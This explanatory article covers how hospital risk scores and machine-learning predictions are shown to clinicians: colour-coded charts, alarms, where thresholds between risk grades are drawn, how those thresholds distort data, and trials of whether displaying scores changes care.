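Two of the charts were versions of the ADDS chart, which the same research group had designed. Two were existing charts with coloured bands, and two did not use colour to mark abnormal readings. Participants made errors on 9.8% of trials with the better ADDS chart and 32.6% with the worst chart, which listed the vital signs as numbers. The existing coloured charts were in between, at about 24%.

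Novices made fewer errors with the existing coloured charts than with the uncoloured ones. For health professionals, this difference was not statistically significant, but they made fewer errors with the ADDS charts than with any other. Coloured bands alone were therefore not enough to make a chart work well for them.

Speed improved more consistently. The professionals were fastest with the ADDS charts and slowest with the list of numbers. They were faster with one of the existing coloured charts than with either uncoloured chart. With the other coloured chart, they were significantly faster only in comparison with the list of numbers.

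The six charts also differed in paper size, layout and the way they displayed each vital sign, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement was due to colour. *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach* (Christofidis, 2015) describes several follow-up experiments, the first of which tested whether clinicians do best with the chart they already know. Of the 101 clinicians who took part, nearly all of them nurses, 64 used one of the existing coloured charts at work and 37 used an uncoloured chart with graphs. Both groups were faster and more accurate with the ADDS charts than with the familiar design. The coloured-chart users made about 1.6 times as many errors on their own chart as on the best ADDS chart, and the uncoloured-chart users made about 5.4 times as many on a chart very similar to their own.

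In another experiment, colour helped only when the rest of the display was clear. The participants, 41 nurses and 113 novices, looked for abnormal blood pressures and heart rates. Coloured bands made them faster and more accurate when each vital sign had its own graph, but gave no significant benefit when the two overlapped on one graph. Australian clinicians had said in a 2009 survey that they preferred overlapping graphs and found deterioration easier to detect on them, so preference was again a poor guide to performance.

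The experiment that comes closest to isolating colour used 188 novices. In it, Christofidis compared charts that had coloured bands on the graphs with charts that gave the cut-offs in a separate table. She also varied whether the charts already showed the patient's early warning scores.

| Scores on the chart | Time saved with coloured bands (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) |
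|---|---|---|
| Absent | 3.94 seconds (3.40 to 4.48) | 2.24 percentage points (0.75 to 3.73) |
| Present | 0.69 seconds (0.32 to 1.06) | No significant difference |

A screen that displays a model's output is more like the second row, because the software has already calculated the score. Coloured bands saved much less time when participants didn't have to work out which readings were abnormal. A saving of 0.69 seconds per patient would come to about 20 seconds on a list of 30.

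Even this experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of colour, because the coloured bands also put the cut-offs on the graph, where participants were already looking. Black lines in the same places might have worked as well. *Effects of colour-coded compartmentalised syringe trays on anaesthetic drug error detection* has a similar problem, because its colour-coded trays also had compartments. The 53 anaesthetic staff who checked trays of syringes for mistakes were more accurate with the colour-coded trays. The gain was clear on trays that contained no mistake, so the colour-coded trays seem to have reduced false alarms.

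In this case, clinicians' preferences match the experimental results. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care describes a survey in which respondents preferred graphs with graded colouring that corresponded to a score or a response.

### Colour scales on medical images

Radiologists and cardiologists have used colour to represent numbers for longer than designers of risk displays have, and they have found that the choice of colours affects the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) asked people with relevant expertise to find areas of low shear stress, the drag of blood along the artery wall. These areas help to locate early heart disease. Participants made fewer diagnostic mistakes with a colour scale designed to suit human vision than with the usual rainbow. Doctors had at first defended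 the rainbow because it was familiar, vivid and attractive.

Rainbow colour scales can make small differences look large. *Over the rainbow* (Saxon, 2015) describes an artery image in which the red and yellow areas look very different although their values are fairly close. *Colour maps for representation of quantitative metrics in radiology* (Sollmann, Wetscherek and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in heart scans, where a reader may mistake a change of colour for an edge in the tissue. A risk threshold deliberately creates a similar edge between the patients at 29% and 31%, although their risks differ by only two percentage points.

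Van Belle and Van Calster rejected the rainbow scale for their risk charts because of these artificial edges and because its colours have no obvious order, so readers have to keep checking the key. They chose a scale that runs from dark green to pale cream. Their paper presents a method and examples but does not show that clinicians read the charts correctly.

Brightness can also mislead. According to *Color Maps*, a paper on quantitative MRI, yellow is the brightest colour to the human eye and attracts the most attention, although it isn't at either end of the rainbow. Yellow is the middle grade on a traffic-light display, so a list with bright yellow and dark red dots may draw a nurse to the less urgent patients first, unless the designer makes the red dots larger or puts the most urgent patients at the top. *Color Maps* also says that no formal data exist on how often clinicians misread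 images because of non-standard colours.

Colour can also make doctors more likely to report disease. In *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, doctors read emergency CT scans with and without colour maps of the heart muscle. With the maps, their average sensitivity rose from 34% to 46%, but their specificity fell from 83% to 75%. Overall accuracy rose only from 55% to 58%. The maps seem to have made the doctors more willing to call a scan abnormal, but only slightly better at distinguishing abnormal scans from normal ones.

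### Alarms with more than two levels

Grades can also change how staff respond to alerts. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term *likelihood alarm* for an alarm whose level depends on how likely the event is. The usual alternative is a binary alarm, which either sounds or doesn't.

The invented ward shows what an extra level can do. Suppose the nurses have time to visit only 63 of the 126 patients who trigger an alert. With a binary alarm, they can't tell these patients apart, so they choose more or less at random and reach half of the 30 who will deteriorate. With yellow and red alerts, they can visit all 40 red patients and 23 of the yellow ones. The hospital could add a fourth level by splitting yellow at 15%. Nine of the 36 patients in the upper group would deteriorate, as would five of the 50 in the lower group.

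| Levels, counting no alert as one | Patients visited | Deteriorating patients reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Any 63 of the 126 | 15 |
| Three | 40 red, 23 yellow | About 20 |
| Four | 40 red, 23 upper yellow | About 22 |

For the same amount of work, the third level helps staff reach about five more patients who will deteriorate, and the fourth about two more. A ranked list of exact probabilities might add a few more. But staff now have a reason to neglect yellow patients. With three levels, about ten of the 63 yellow patients whom nobody visits will deteriorate.

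People in experiments use the extra levels of graded alerts. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants perform a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using either colour or synthetic speech. The graded alerts helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily increasing the demands on their attention.

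*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared likelihood alarms with binary alarms while participants did a second task. Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Some participants could also check alerts against the raw data. Checking improved their responses to alerts from either system, but with the binary alarm it harmed their performance on the second task. In hospitals, nurses can nearly always check an alert by looking at the patient, and a grade helps them decide which alerts to check first.

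### From the laboratory to the ward

The chart experiments are probably better evidence of which designs are better than of how many errors nurses make at work. Half of the charts contained an abnormal reading, and participants knew to look for one. Abnormal readings are less common on most real charts, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Christofidis argues that the differences between designs could be larger on a ward, where staff face distractions and pressure. That is plausible, but her experiments did not test it.

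A bigger limitation is that the chart task always had a right answer. The researchers defined a heart rate above 100 as abnormal, so a participant who reported one was correct. A risk grade leaves the outcome uncertain, and 84% of the yellow patients in the invented ward do not deteriorate. The experiments therefore show that coloured bands help people find readings beyond a set threshold, but they don't show whether the patients with those readings need treatment.

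Some hospital results are encouraging, but they are hard to attribute to the colours. Christofidis mentions clinical studies in which the ADDS chart was associated with a 45% reduction in cardiac arrests and an 11% reduction in mortality among intensive care admissions. When a Canberra hospital introduced an earlier colour-coded chart, it had fewer deaths and fewer unexpected admissions to intensive care, but it had also trained its staff and changed how they monitored vital signs.

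The alarm experiments resemble ward work less than the chart experiments do. Participants can get each level of alarm many times in an hour and learn how often it is right, but a nurse may see only a few red alerts in a week. If she treats a patient with a red alert and the patient stays well, she can't easily tell whether the alert was false or her treatment worked. She is unlikely to learn from experience that red alerts are right about 40% of the time, so she may need to be told.

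### Continuous or segmented scales

A display can show risk as a smooth gradient or cut it into segments. *Visualizing machine learning-based predictions of postpartum depression risk for lay audiences* (Desai, Harkins and colleagues, 2024) compared these two formats with text alone and a number alone. The 504 participants were lay women aged 18 to 45, not clinicians. Each woman saw all four formats, with different levels of risk, and said which action the display recommended.

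The women chose correctly 93% of the time, with no significant difference between formats, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The gradient was the most popular format, preferred by 43%. No format consistently made women perceive a higher risk, trust their obstetric team more or feel more inclined to seek care. The level of risk had a clearer effect, since women were more willing to accept treatment when the display showed a higher risk.

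This is weak evidence about clinicians, who see many patients and have to choose between them. Designers can combine the two scales by drawing a line with green, yellow and red segments and marking the patient's exact position on it. The patient at 29% would then be at the top of the yellow segment, next to the patient at 31% and far from the one at 9%. The ADDS chart already does this for vital signs, using dots on a graph where the position of each dot shows the value and the coloured band behind it shows the grade.

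### Colour vision and conventions

Among people of European descent, about one man in 12 and one woman in 200 have trouble telling red from green. A hospital can solve this by always pairing colour with another signal. It can print "high" beside the red dot, use a triangle for red and a circle for green, or put the red patients at the top of the list. Horswill and colleagues report that the designers of the ADDS chart made the colours denser as readings became more abnormal, partly to help colour-blind staff. Differences in density also show up in a black-and-white photocopy, where red and green may look alike.

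*Design errors in vital sign charts used in consultant-led maternity units* reports that 36 of 120 British maternity charts had at least one design error that could confuse staff, make the chart hard to use or endanger patients. Poor use of colour was one of the most common problems.

Staff also expect colours to mean what they mean on other equipment. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, assigns colours by how urgently somebody must respond. A high-priority alarm light flashes red, a medium-priority light flashes yellow more slowly, and a low-priority light is steady yellow or cyan. A red light on a bedside monitor can therefore mean that a patient needs help within moments, whereas a red dot in the invented ward means a risk of 30% or more at some time during the stay. A nurse who treats the two alike will rush to patients who could have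 waited, and may eventually take red less seriously on both displays.

The same colours can also mean different things within one hospital. A green alert at Hartford HealthCare marks a patient who may soon go home, and a Kenyan language-model tool described in a later section uses green, yellow and red to grade the clinician's decisions. A display should therefore include a written label explaining what its colours grade.

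Green is probably the most dangerous of the three colours, because it is easy to read as "safe". Most green patients in the invented ward do not deteriorate, but the ten who do account for a quarter of all deteriorations there. A patient with a 7.9% risk is also green, although that is about seven times the green average of 1.1%. The colour is a poor reason for a nurse to stop worrying about a patient, especially if the worry comes from something the model cannot measure, such as the patient's appearance.

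A hospital can reduce this danger by leaving low-risk patients uncoloured and reserving colour for those who need attention. The nurse then sees no signal instead of a reassuring one. Patients without a score, perhaps because nobody has taken their blood pressure yet, need a separate mark so that they don't look the same as low-risk patients.

### Grade, number or both?

The case for showing only a grade is that staff can find it quickly and agree on what to do. A grade also avoids implying that a model can distinguish a 16% risk from an 18% risk when it can't do so reliably. It can also suit a score that isn't a probability, such as Epic's End of Life Care Index, which clinicians might otherwise read as a percentage.

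The argument for showing only the number is that a clinician can then decide for herself how much risk is too much. A false alarm matters little if it leads to an extra set of vital signs, but much more if it leads to a transfer to intensive care, so the two decisions need different thresholds. She can also update a number when new results arrive. A positive blood test raised the woman's risk from 16% to about 43%, which nobody could have calculated from "yellow". But the number is useful only if the model is well calibrated.

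Showing both the colour and the number takes more space, but each makes up for some of what the other lacks. The main worry is that clinicians may ignore the number. They would then treat the patients at 29% and 31% as differently as if they saw only the colours.

Parikh and colleagues' experiment with oncologists comes close to comparing grades with numbers directly, since "poor prognosis" is a kind of grade. The grade alone did much worse than a range of months, but the researchers scored the answers in months. Adding the grade to the range produced only three additional accurate answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. The experiment also used words rather than colours and showed one patient at a time, so it didn't test searching across patients, where colour helps most.

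So far, the argument for showing both a colour and a number rests more on reasoning than on experiments with clinicians. A sensible display would use colour in the patient list, where clinicians need to find someone, and put the number beside it or on a banded scale that shows how close the patient is to the next grade. A good test would give clinicians a full list of patients, including some close to a threshold and some the model has graded wrongly, and measure whom they visit first and how well they estimate the risk.

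## Where should the lines between risk grades be drawn?

The invented ward's display marks patients yellow at 8% risk and red at 30%, but we have not yet justified either number. A hospital could set its thresholds by weighing the harm that wrong decisions cause, deciding how often an alert should be right, counting how many patients its staff can visit, or asking a committee. These methods can produce very different thresholds for the same model, which changes what a yellow dot means.

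### When is a risk high enough to act on?

Pauker and Kassirer set out the standard rule in 1980. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to call the rapid response team to a patient whose probability of deteriorating is p. If the patient is going to deteriorate, the call has a net benefit, B. If she isn't, the call has a net harm, H, because it takes the team away from other patients and may lead to needless tests. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, so the nurse should call when

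p × B > (1 − p) × H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × B gives p / (1 − p) > H / B, which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the "profit" of treating a patient who has a disease and the "loss" of treating one who doesn't. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so a hospital needn't measure either one exactly. If a needed call does nine times as much good as a needless call does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it does three times as much good, the threshold is 25%.

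Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95% of patients die or become severely ill if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if doctors find and treat it, and 5% if doctors perform cancer surgery on a benign tumour. The benefit of treating a cancer, B, is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of unnecessary surgery, H, is 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%.

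A statistician with only the data might instead choose the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients, which was 31%. ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61% at the 6% threshold, compared with 88% and 85% at 31%. In that dataset 41% of the patients had cancer, so for every 1,000 patients, moving the threshold from 6% to 31% would prevent about 142 unnecessary operations but miss about 41 more cancers. By Wynants and colleagues' estimates, the change would spare about 7 patients from death or severe illness and cause it in about 33 others. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors does more harm because it means counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

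Few hospitals have estimates like these. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. A surgeon who would accept 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found has a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), which is again about 6%.

The same arithmetic can show how an existing threshold weighs missed cases against false alarms. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* applies it to the suggestion that doctors consider statins at a 7.5% cardiovascular risk. That threshold implies that misclassifying a patient who will have the disease is 12 times worse than misclassifying one who won't. Thresholds can be far lower when an unnecessary action has minor consequences. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* considers thresholds from 0.1% to 1% for tests that prepare for a transfusion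 after hip or knee replacement. A clinician who chose 0.1% would accept up to 999 unnecessary rounds of testing to identify one patient who needs blood, and one who chose 1% would accept up to 99.

In the invented ward, the yellow line at 8% implies that staff would accept up to 11.5 needless responses for each needed one, and the red line at 30% implies about 2.3. Both lines make sense if the colours trigger different actions. If both triggered a call to the rapid response team, the formula would justify only one line, and staff would use the other only to decide whom to visit first.

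### Comparing cut-offs by net benefit

Hospitals often have to choose between cut-offs that somebody else has already set. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in 2006, called decision curve analysis, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains for clinicians. It scores each policy by its *net benefit*. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer, gives the formula as

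net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients, and t the threshold probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. The term t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so the formula converts false positives into the same unit as true positives and then subtracts them.

In the invented ward, an alert for yellow and red patients has 30 true positives and 96 false positives per 1,000 patients. If t is 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, and the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.096/9 = 0.0193. That is as good as catching 19 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The next table compares this alert with an alert for red patients only and with acting on every patient. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

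| t | Red only | Yellow and red | Every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0158 | 0.0290 | 0.0303 |
| 10% | 0.0133 | 0.0193 | −0.0667 |
| 25% | 0.0080 | −0.0020 | −0.2800 |

At 10%, the hospital should alert staff to yellow and red patients. At 25%, it should alert them to red patients only, and including yellow patients would be worse than sending no alerts. The model and the patients are the same in both rows, so the better cut-off depends only on how the harm of a needless response compares with the benefit of a needed one.

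The two alerts are equally good when t is 16%, the share of yellow patients who deteriorate. In general, adding a grade to an alert is worthwhile if the grade's own PPV is higher than t. When t is 1%, staff should act on everyone, because even green patients have an average risk of 1.1%.

*Decision curve analysis*, on confidence intervals for net benefit, points out that t normally determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight a false positive gets. In the invented ward, the hospital had already fixed the lines at 8% and 30%, so t only set the weight. If t is 10% and the model is well calibrated, the hospital could do slightly better by moving the yellow line from 8% to 10%.

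Net benefit gives the ninety-sixth false alarm the same weight as the first, which is a weakness on busy wards. A needless visit does more harm when the team is already late for another patient. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about long waiting lists, where a false positive delays treatment for somebody who needs it. A staff shortage therefore raises H, which raises the threshold.

### How working tools set their lines

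The designers of the working tools described below used other methods to set the boundaries between grades. The method determines what a reader can infer from a grade and how that inference can become wrong.

| Basis for the lines | What a reader can infer from a grade | What makes the inference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit | The risk justifies a particular action | Poor calibration, or a change in staffing that alters the cost of acting |
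| Target PPV | A known share of flagged patients will have the event | A change in how common the event is, or in calibration |
| Percentile | The patient ranks high in a reference group | Patients who differ from the reference group |
| Consensus | The risk that the committee saw in its data | Any later change in patients or treatment |

**Target PPV.** During the first wave of COVID-19, NYU Langone Health in New York needed to free beds by finding patients who could safely leave. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting tool. It estimates the probability of a favourable outcome, meaning the patient avoids death, intensive care, substantial oxygen support and readmission for the next 96 hours.

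The team chose its two thresholds using records from patients it had excluded from the model's training. The tool shows predictions above 0.817 in green, those between 0.583 and 0.817 in orange, and the rest in red. In those records, a favourable outcome followed 90% of predictions above 0.817 and 80% of all predictions above 0.583.

| Colour | Threshold | Favourable outcomes in past records | Favourable outcomes in live use |
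|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.817 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Orange | 0.583 to 0.817 | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Red | Below 0.583 | 7.9% | 23.5% |

The 80% target applies to green and orange predictions together, and the green ones raise the average. An orange patient's chance of doing well was 67%, but a doctor who heard that the team had set the orange line at 80% might assume it was 80%.

The live results come from ten days in May 2020, when 44.0% of patients had adverse events, compared with 51.6% in the earlier records. The share of favourable outcomes rose in every colour and tripled in red, which was much less stable than green. The change in green was in the safe direction, but if patients had become sicker instead, green's share could have fallen below 90% without any change on the screen.

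These are percentages of predictions. The tool made a new one every half hour, so a patient who stayed green for two days counted 96 times. Red also included patients who were already on substantial oxygen support, which in the model strongly predicted that they would still need it in the coming days. We can therefore infer little from the 7.9% about a red patient who was not on that support.

A green grade also did not mean that a patient was ready to go home. Before the launch, medical students and doctors reviewed 30 green patients and judged 23 of the predictions clinically valid. Most of the other seven patients had a problem unrelated to COVID-19, such as an untreated dental abscess.

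**Percentiles.** Public hospitals in the Austrian state of Styria use a tool that predicts delirium (sudden confusion) and have tried a similar one for dysphagia (difficulty swallowing). Both tools show a red icon for the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, a yellow icon for the next 10%, and no icon for the other 85%. In *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues (2026) explain that the delirium tool's designers based these percentages on how common delirium was and on the resources available to prevent it.

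A percentile cut-off can flag many more patients than intended, although it appeals to managers because it seems to fix the workload in advance. Franceschini and colleagues found that on a trauma ward in Graz, the delirium tool flagged 638 of 2,002 patients (32%), about twice the intended share. The percentiles evidently came from a wider group of patients, and a larger share of the trauma patients had risks above the resulting cut-offs.

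| Grade | Patients | Developed delirium | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, "very high risk" | 296 | 106 | 36% |
| Yellow, "high risk" | 342 | 59 | 17% |
| No symbol, "low risk" | 1,364 | 24 | 1.8% |

The grades separated the patients well, although the figure for red is somewhat inflated. The researchers counted 21 patients as cases only because they had delirium during an earlier stay, and the tool automatically gives such patients its highest score. Without them, the share of red-grade patients counted as cases would be about 31%.

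Franceschini and colleagues acknowledge that a ward may be unable to offer preventive care to 32% of its patients, and suggest adjusting the grades if so. Flagging only the red patients would reduce the share to 15%, but the tool would then catch 56% of delirium cases instead of 87%. Yellow patients would also lose their symbol although their risk had not changed, so staff would need to know that a patient without a symbol could now be at yellow-level risk.

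The hospital could instead recalculate the percentiles every day for each ward, so that the tool always flagged 15% of patients. But the grades would then be ranks that didn't correspond to fixed levels of risk. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* accepts that offering a scarce resource to the higher-risk half of a population can be reasonable if doctors say openly that this is the reason for the threshold. It also warns that many published "optimal" cut-offs for heart patients do little more than mark the middle of the group studied.

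Johns Hopkins used ten risk levels in a tool for emergency doctors deciding which patients with suspected COVID-19 to admit. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians and technical staff agreed on the thresholds after looking at graphs, calibration curves and tables of how often each outcome occurred. They wanted to spread patients over a scale from 1 (low risk) to 10 (high risk).

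The scale combines predictions of two different events. Levels 1 to 6 depend on the patient's risk of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, and levels 8 to 10 on the risk of needing critical care within 24 hours. A patient can reach level 7 through either risk. The scale is convenient for a doctor who has to choose between sending a patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. But a doctor can't treat the steps as equal, because levels 5 and 6 are degrees of the same risk, whereas level 8 is based on a different one.

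The risk of death at the top levels also fell over time. In records from before the tool went live, 6.7% of patients at levels 9 and 10 died within 24 hours. After doctors could see the levels, 2.9% did. Hinson and colleagues don't credit the tool with the fall, because they had no control group and treatment changed during the pandemic. A doctor who interpreted level 9 using the older figures would still have overestimated the risk of death.

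### Round numbers without a derivation

Some designs are published without a reason for where their lines fall. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (Coppola, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a display, not yet used in any hospital, for children in hospital with a common bacterial pneumonia. A child would be green if her probability of needing oxygen was below 20%, yellow from 20% to 40%, and red above 40%. The paper gives actions for each colour, including checking vital signs every two to four hours for yellow and a respiratory therapy consultation within two hours for red, but it doesn't explain why the lines are at 20% and 40%.

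Coppola and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 35% gives the best balance between sensitivity (93%) and specificity (91%), and that lowering it to 25% would raise sensitivity to 98% and reduce specificity to 82%. Both thresholds fall inside their yellow grade, so the colour does not change at either one.

Under the decision threshold formula, putting the red line at 40% implies that the benefit of responding to a child who needs oxygen is only one and a half times the harm of a needless response. That ratio seems too low for a response consisting of a consultation, closer monitoring and an early conversation with the intensive care team. The green line also looks too high. In the study, 42 of the 206 children (20.4%) needed oxygen, so a child with almost average risk would be classed as green and on course for a typical discharge.

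Coppola and colleagues did calibrate the model's outputs, but 42 children who needed oxygen are too few for a reliable check of the result.

### The same cut-off at another site

The same risk grade can mean something different on another ward, even if the cut-offs stay the same. *Evaluation of a Machine Learning-Based Dysphagia Prediction Tool in Clinical Routine* (Jauk, Kramer and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of the Austrian dysphagia tool's use on two wards of the same hospital. The tool predicted dysphagia or the pneumonia it can cause. The table combines the patients it graded red or yellow.

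| | Internal medicine | Geriatric |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,048 | 222 |
| Had dysphagia | 5.9% | 16.2% |
| Flagged by the tool | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| PPV | 22.7% | 55.2% |
| Sensitivity | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| Had dysphagia without a flag | 1.9% | 10.4% |

A nurse who moved from internal medicine to the geriatric ward would see the same icons, but a flagged patient there would be more than twice as likely to have dysphagia as one in internal medicine. An empty cell (last row) is the bigger danger, because it meant a risk of about 1 in 50 in internal medicine and 1 in 10 on the geriatric ward, where the tool missed more than half of the cases.

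Dysphagia was more common among the geriatric patients, and the model was worse at distinguishing those who had it from those who didn't (AUC 0.76, against 0.84 for the other patients). Jauk and colleagues suggest lowering the geriatric ward's threshold, which would catch more cases but would not improve how the model ranks patients by risk. The geriatric figures are imprecise because the tool flagged only 29 admissions on that ward. Some of the difference between the groups may come from how staff recorded dysphagia, since most geriatric cases appeared in the records as procedures such as swallowing therapy, and most other cases appeared in discharge summaries.

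Recalibration can correct part of this drift. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* tested a British model on young adults with psychosis in the Netherlands. The original version was more useful than treating everybody or nobody only at thresholds of 25% or more. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities to Dutch patients, it was useful from 17%. A Dutch clinic acting at 20% would therefore have gained nothing from the original version, even if 20% was the right balance of harms and benefits.

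### Should everybody use the same line?

Wynants and colleagues argue that there is usually no universally best threshold. The right threshold depends on the action, the health system, costs that few studies measure well, and the patient, who may weigh the outcomes differently from her doctor. A threshold chosen purely from data can also change when researchers draw a new sample from the same population.

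Even official thresholds change. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a government task force later raised it. For these reasons, Wynants and colleagues recommend that researchers report a model's performance at several thresholds. When there is time to talk, they would tell the patient her own probability and let her decide.

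Staff on a ward at night have little time to talk. Wynants and colleagues accept that in triage and emergencies, risk groups tied to recommended actions make decisions easier. An automatic alert also needs a threshold, such as the score of 60 used by a system covered in the next section. If each nurse used a different threshold for calling for help, a patient's care would depend on who was on shift.

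If a hospital sets no threshold, clinicians still apply their own, which nobody can see or check. These private thresholds are not obviously better than a shared one. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that physicians often misjudge the risks of individual patients, that they don't use the threshold method when making decisions, and that the thresholds they state differ from those at which they treat.

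The two positions can be reconciled. Staff on one ward need a shared trigger for each action, but that trigger need not be the same at every hospital that bought the software. The Austrian results are a good reason to give the geriatric ward its own line. A shared trigger can also set only the minimum response, so that a nurse who is worried about a patient at 29% can still call the team.

### How thresholds distort the data

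Shared triggers can also distort risk models in a way that is harder to see. If doctors treat only the patients on one side of a cutoff, the records will show a jump in outcomes there, and a model trained on those records may reproduce the jump as if the disease, rather than the treatment, had caused it.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues looked for such jumps in the records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, and of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital over three decades. They used a type of model that gives each measurement its own risk curve, so they could inspect each curve separately.

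Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is the clearest example. In the most recent Boston data, the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell sharply, although it should keep rising as creatinine rises and the kidneys get sicker. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring probably protected the sickest patients, and that some patients with lower readings might have benefited from the same care.

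Sodium showed a similar reversal. The risk of death dropped once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, a conventional threshold for moderately high sodium, and doctors also gave more fluids and electrolytes above that level. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Risk also jumped at certain ages. The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded over the three decades, but the one at 80 remained.

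A model that learns these curves can predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous to follow. It would give a patient with very high sodium a low risk score because urgent treatment saved past patients like her. If staff then treated her less urgently because of the score, they would withhold the care that had made it low.

The evidence for this explanation is observational, and the analysis could adjust only for what the records contained. Some jumps may come from having few patients in a range. Lengerich and colleagues say that proving cause and effect would take prospective studies. They also don't want to abolish simple scores, which clinicians need for quick and consistent decisions under pressure.

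Their study concerned cut-offs in laboratory values, vital signs and ages, but an alert threshold could plausibly have the same effect. If the rapid response team visits every patient who reaches 30%, and the visits work, patients at 31% may do better than patients at 29%. A model retrained on those records could learn to assign lower risk to the sicker patients. To prevent this, the hospital would have to record which patients triggered an alert and what staff did in response, and give that information to whoever retrains the model.

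## Does displaying a score change care, or must it trigger a response?

When a patient's risk score crosses a threshold, a hospital can rely on staff to notice it on a passive display or have the software summon someone.

Whether a score is only displayed or also triggers a response, it helps a patient only if it leads a clinician to change the patient's care and the change works. In the invented ward, 30 of the 126 patients flagged yellow or red deteriorate. Suppose the flag changes care for one in five of those 30, and the new care prevents deterioration in one in four of those cases. The hospital would then prevent 1.5 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. A perfect model would flag all 40 patients who deteriorate, and at the same rates the hospital would prevent 2. If the hospital kept the imperfect model but persuaded staff to change care for two in five, it would prevent 3.

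### Trials that gave clinicians a score and nothing else

In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, doctors almost never changed their plans after seeing a fairly accurate risk score (ReachMD, *MARS-ED Trial*, 2026). The score, RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days. Researchers in Maastricht randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus the score. Doctors in the score group assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan before seeing the score.

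RISKINDEX predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgements, collected through questions about concern, severity and surprise. Yet doctors changed the plan for only 1 of the 644 patients in the score group, so the true rate of change at that hospital was very probably below 1%. The trial's entry on Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch research register, defines a change broadly, to include extra tests and limits on treatment, such as a decision not to resuscitate. Doctors reported the changes themselves, so the count would miss any influence they were unaware of.

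The score differed from what doctors expected about half the time (higher in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%), but they still kept to their plans. This may be partly because they had just made those plans and would have had to reverse themselves to use the score. Parikh and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why the oncologists in their study rarely changed their recommendations. Doctors may also have kept to their plans because a high risk of death within a month doesn't indicate which treatment would lower it.

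Forty-five patients died in each group. This is weak evidence on whether the score saves lives, because a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of two percentage points in mortality. The number of changed plans is more informative, because a score can't improve a decision that clinicians leave unchanged.

REVeAL-HF, an American trial in 3,124 hospital patients with heart failure, used an alert to show clinicians each patient's risk of dying within 12 months, so they did not have to look for the score. The Hospitalist reports that 38.9% of patients in the alert group died or returned to hospital within a year, compared with 39.3% in the usual-care group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from those percentages, runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of the alert to 3 against it. The alert had no apparent effect on treatment either, according to MDedge's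 *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes*.

An alert can therefore reach clinicians without changing what they do. This alert was only descriptive, so doctors had to work out how to respond. They may also have had little treatment to add, because only about 29% of the patients had an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) below 40%, the group in which the evidence for most heart failure drugs is strongest.

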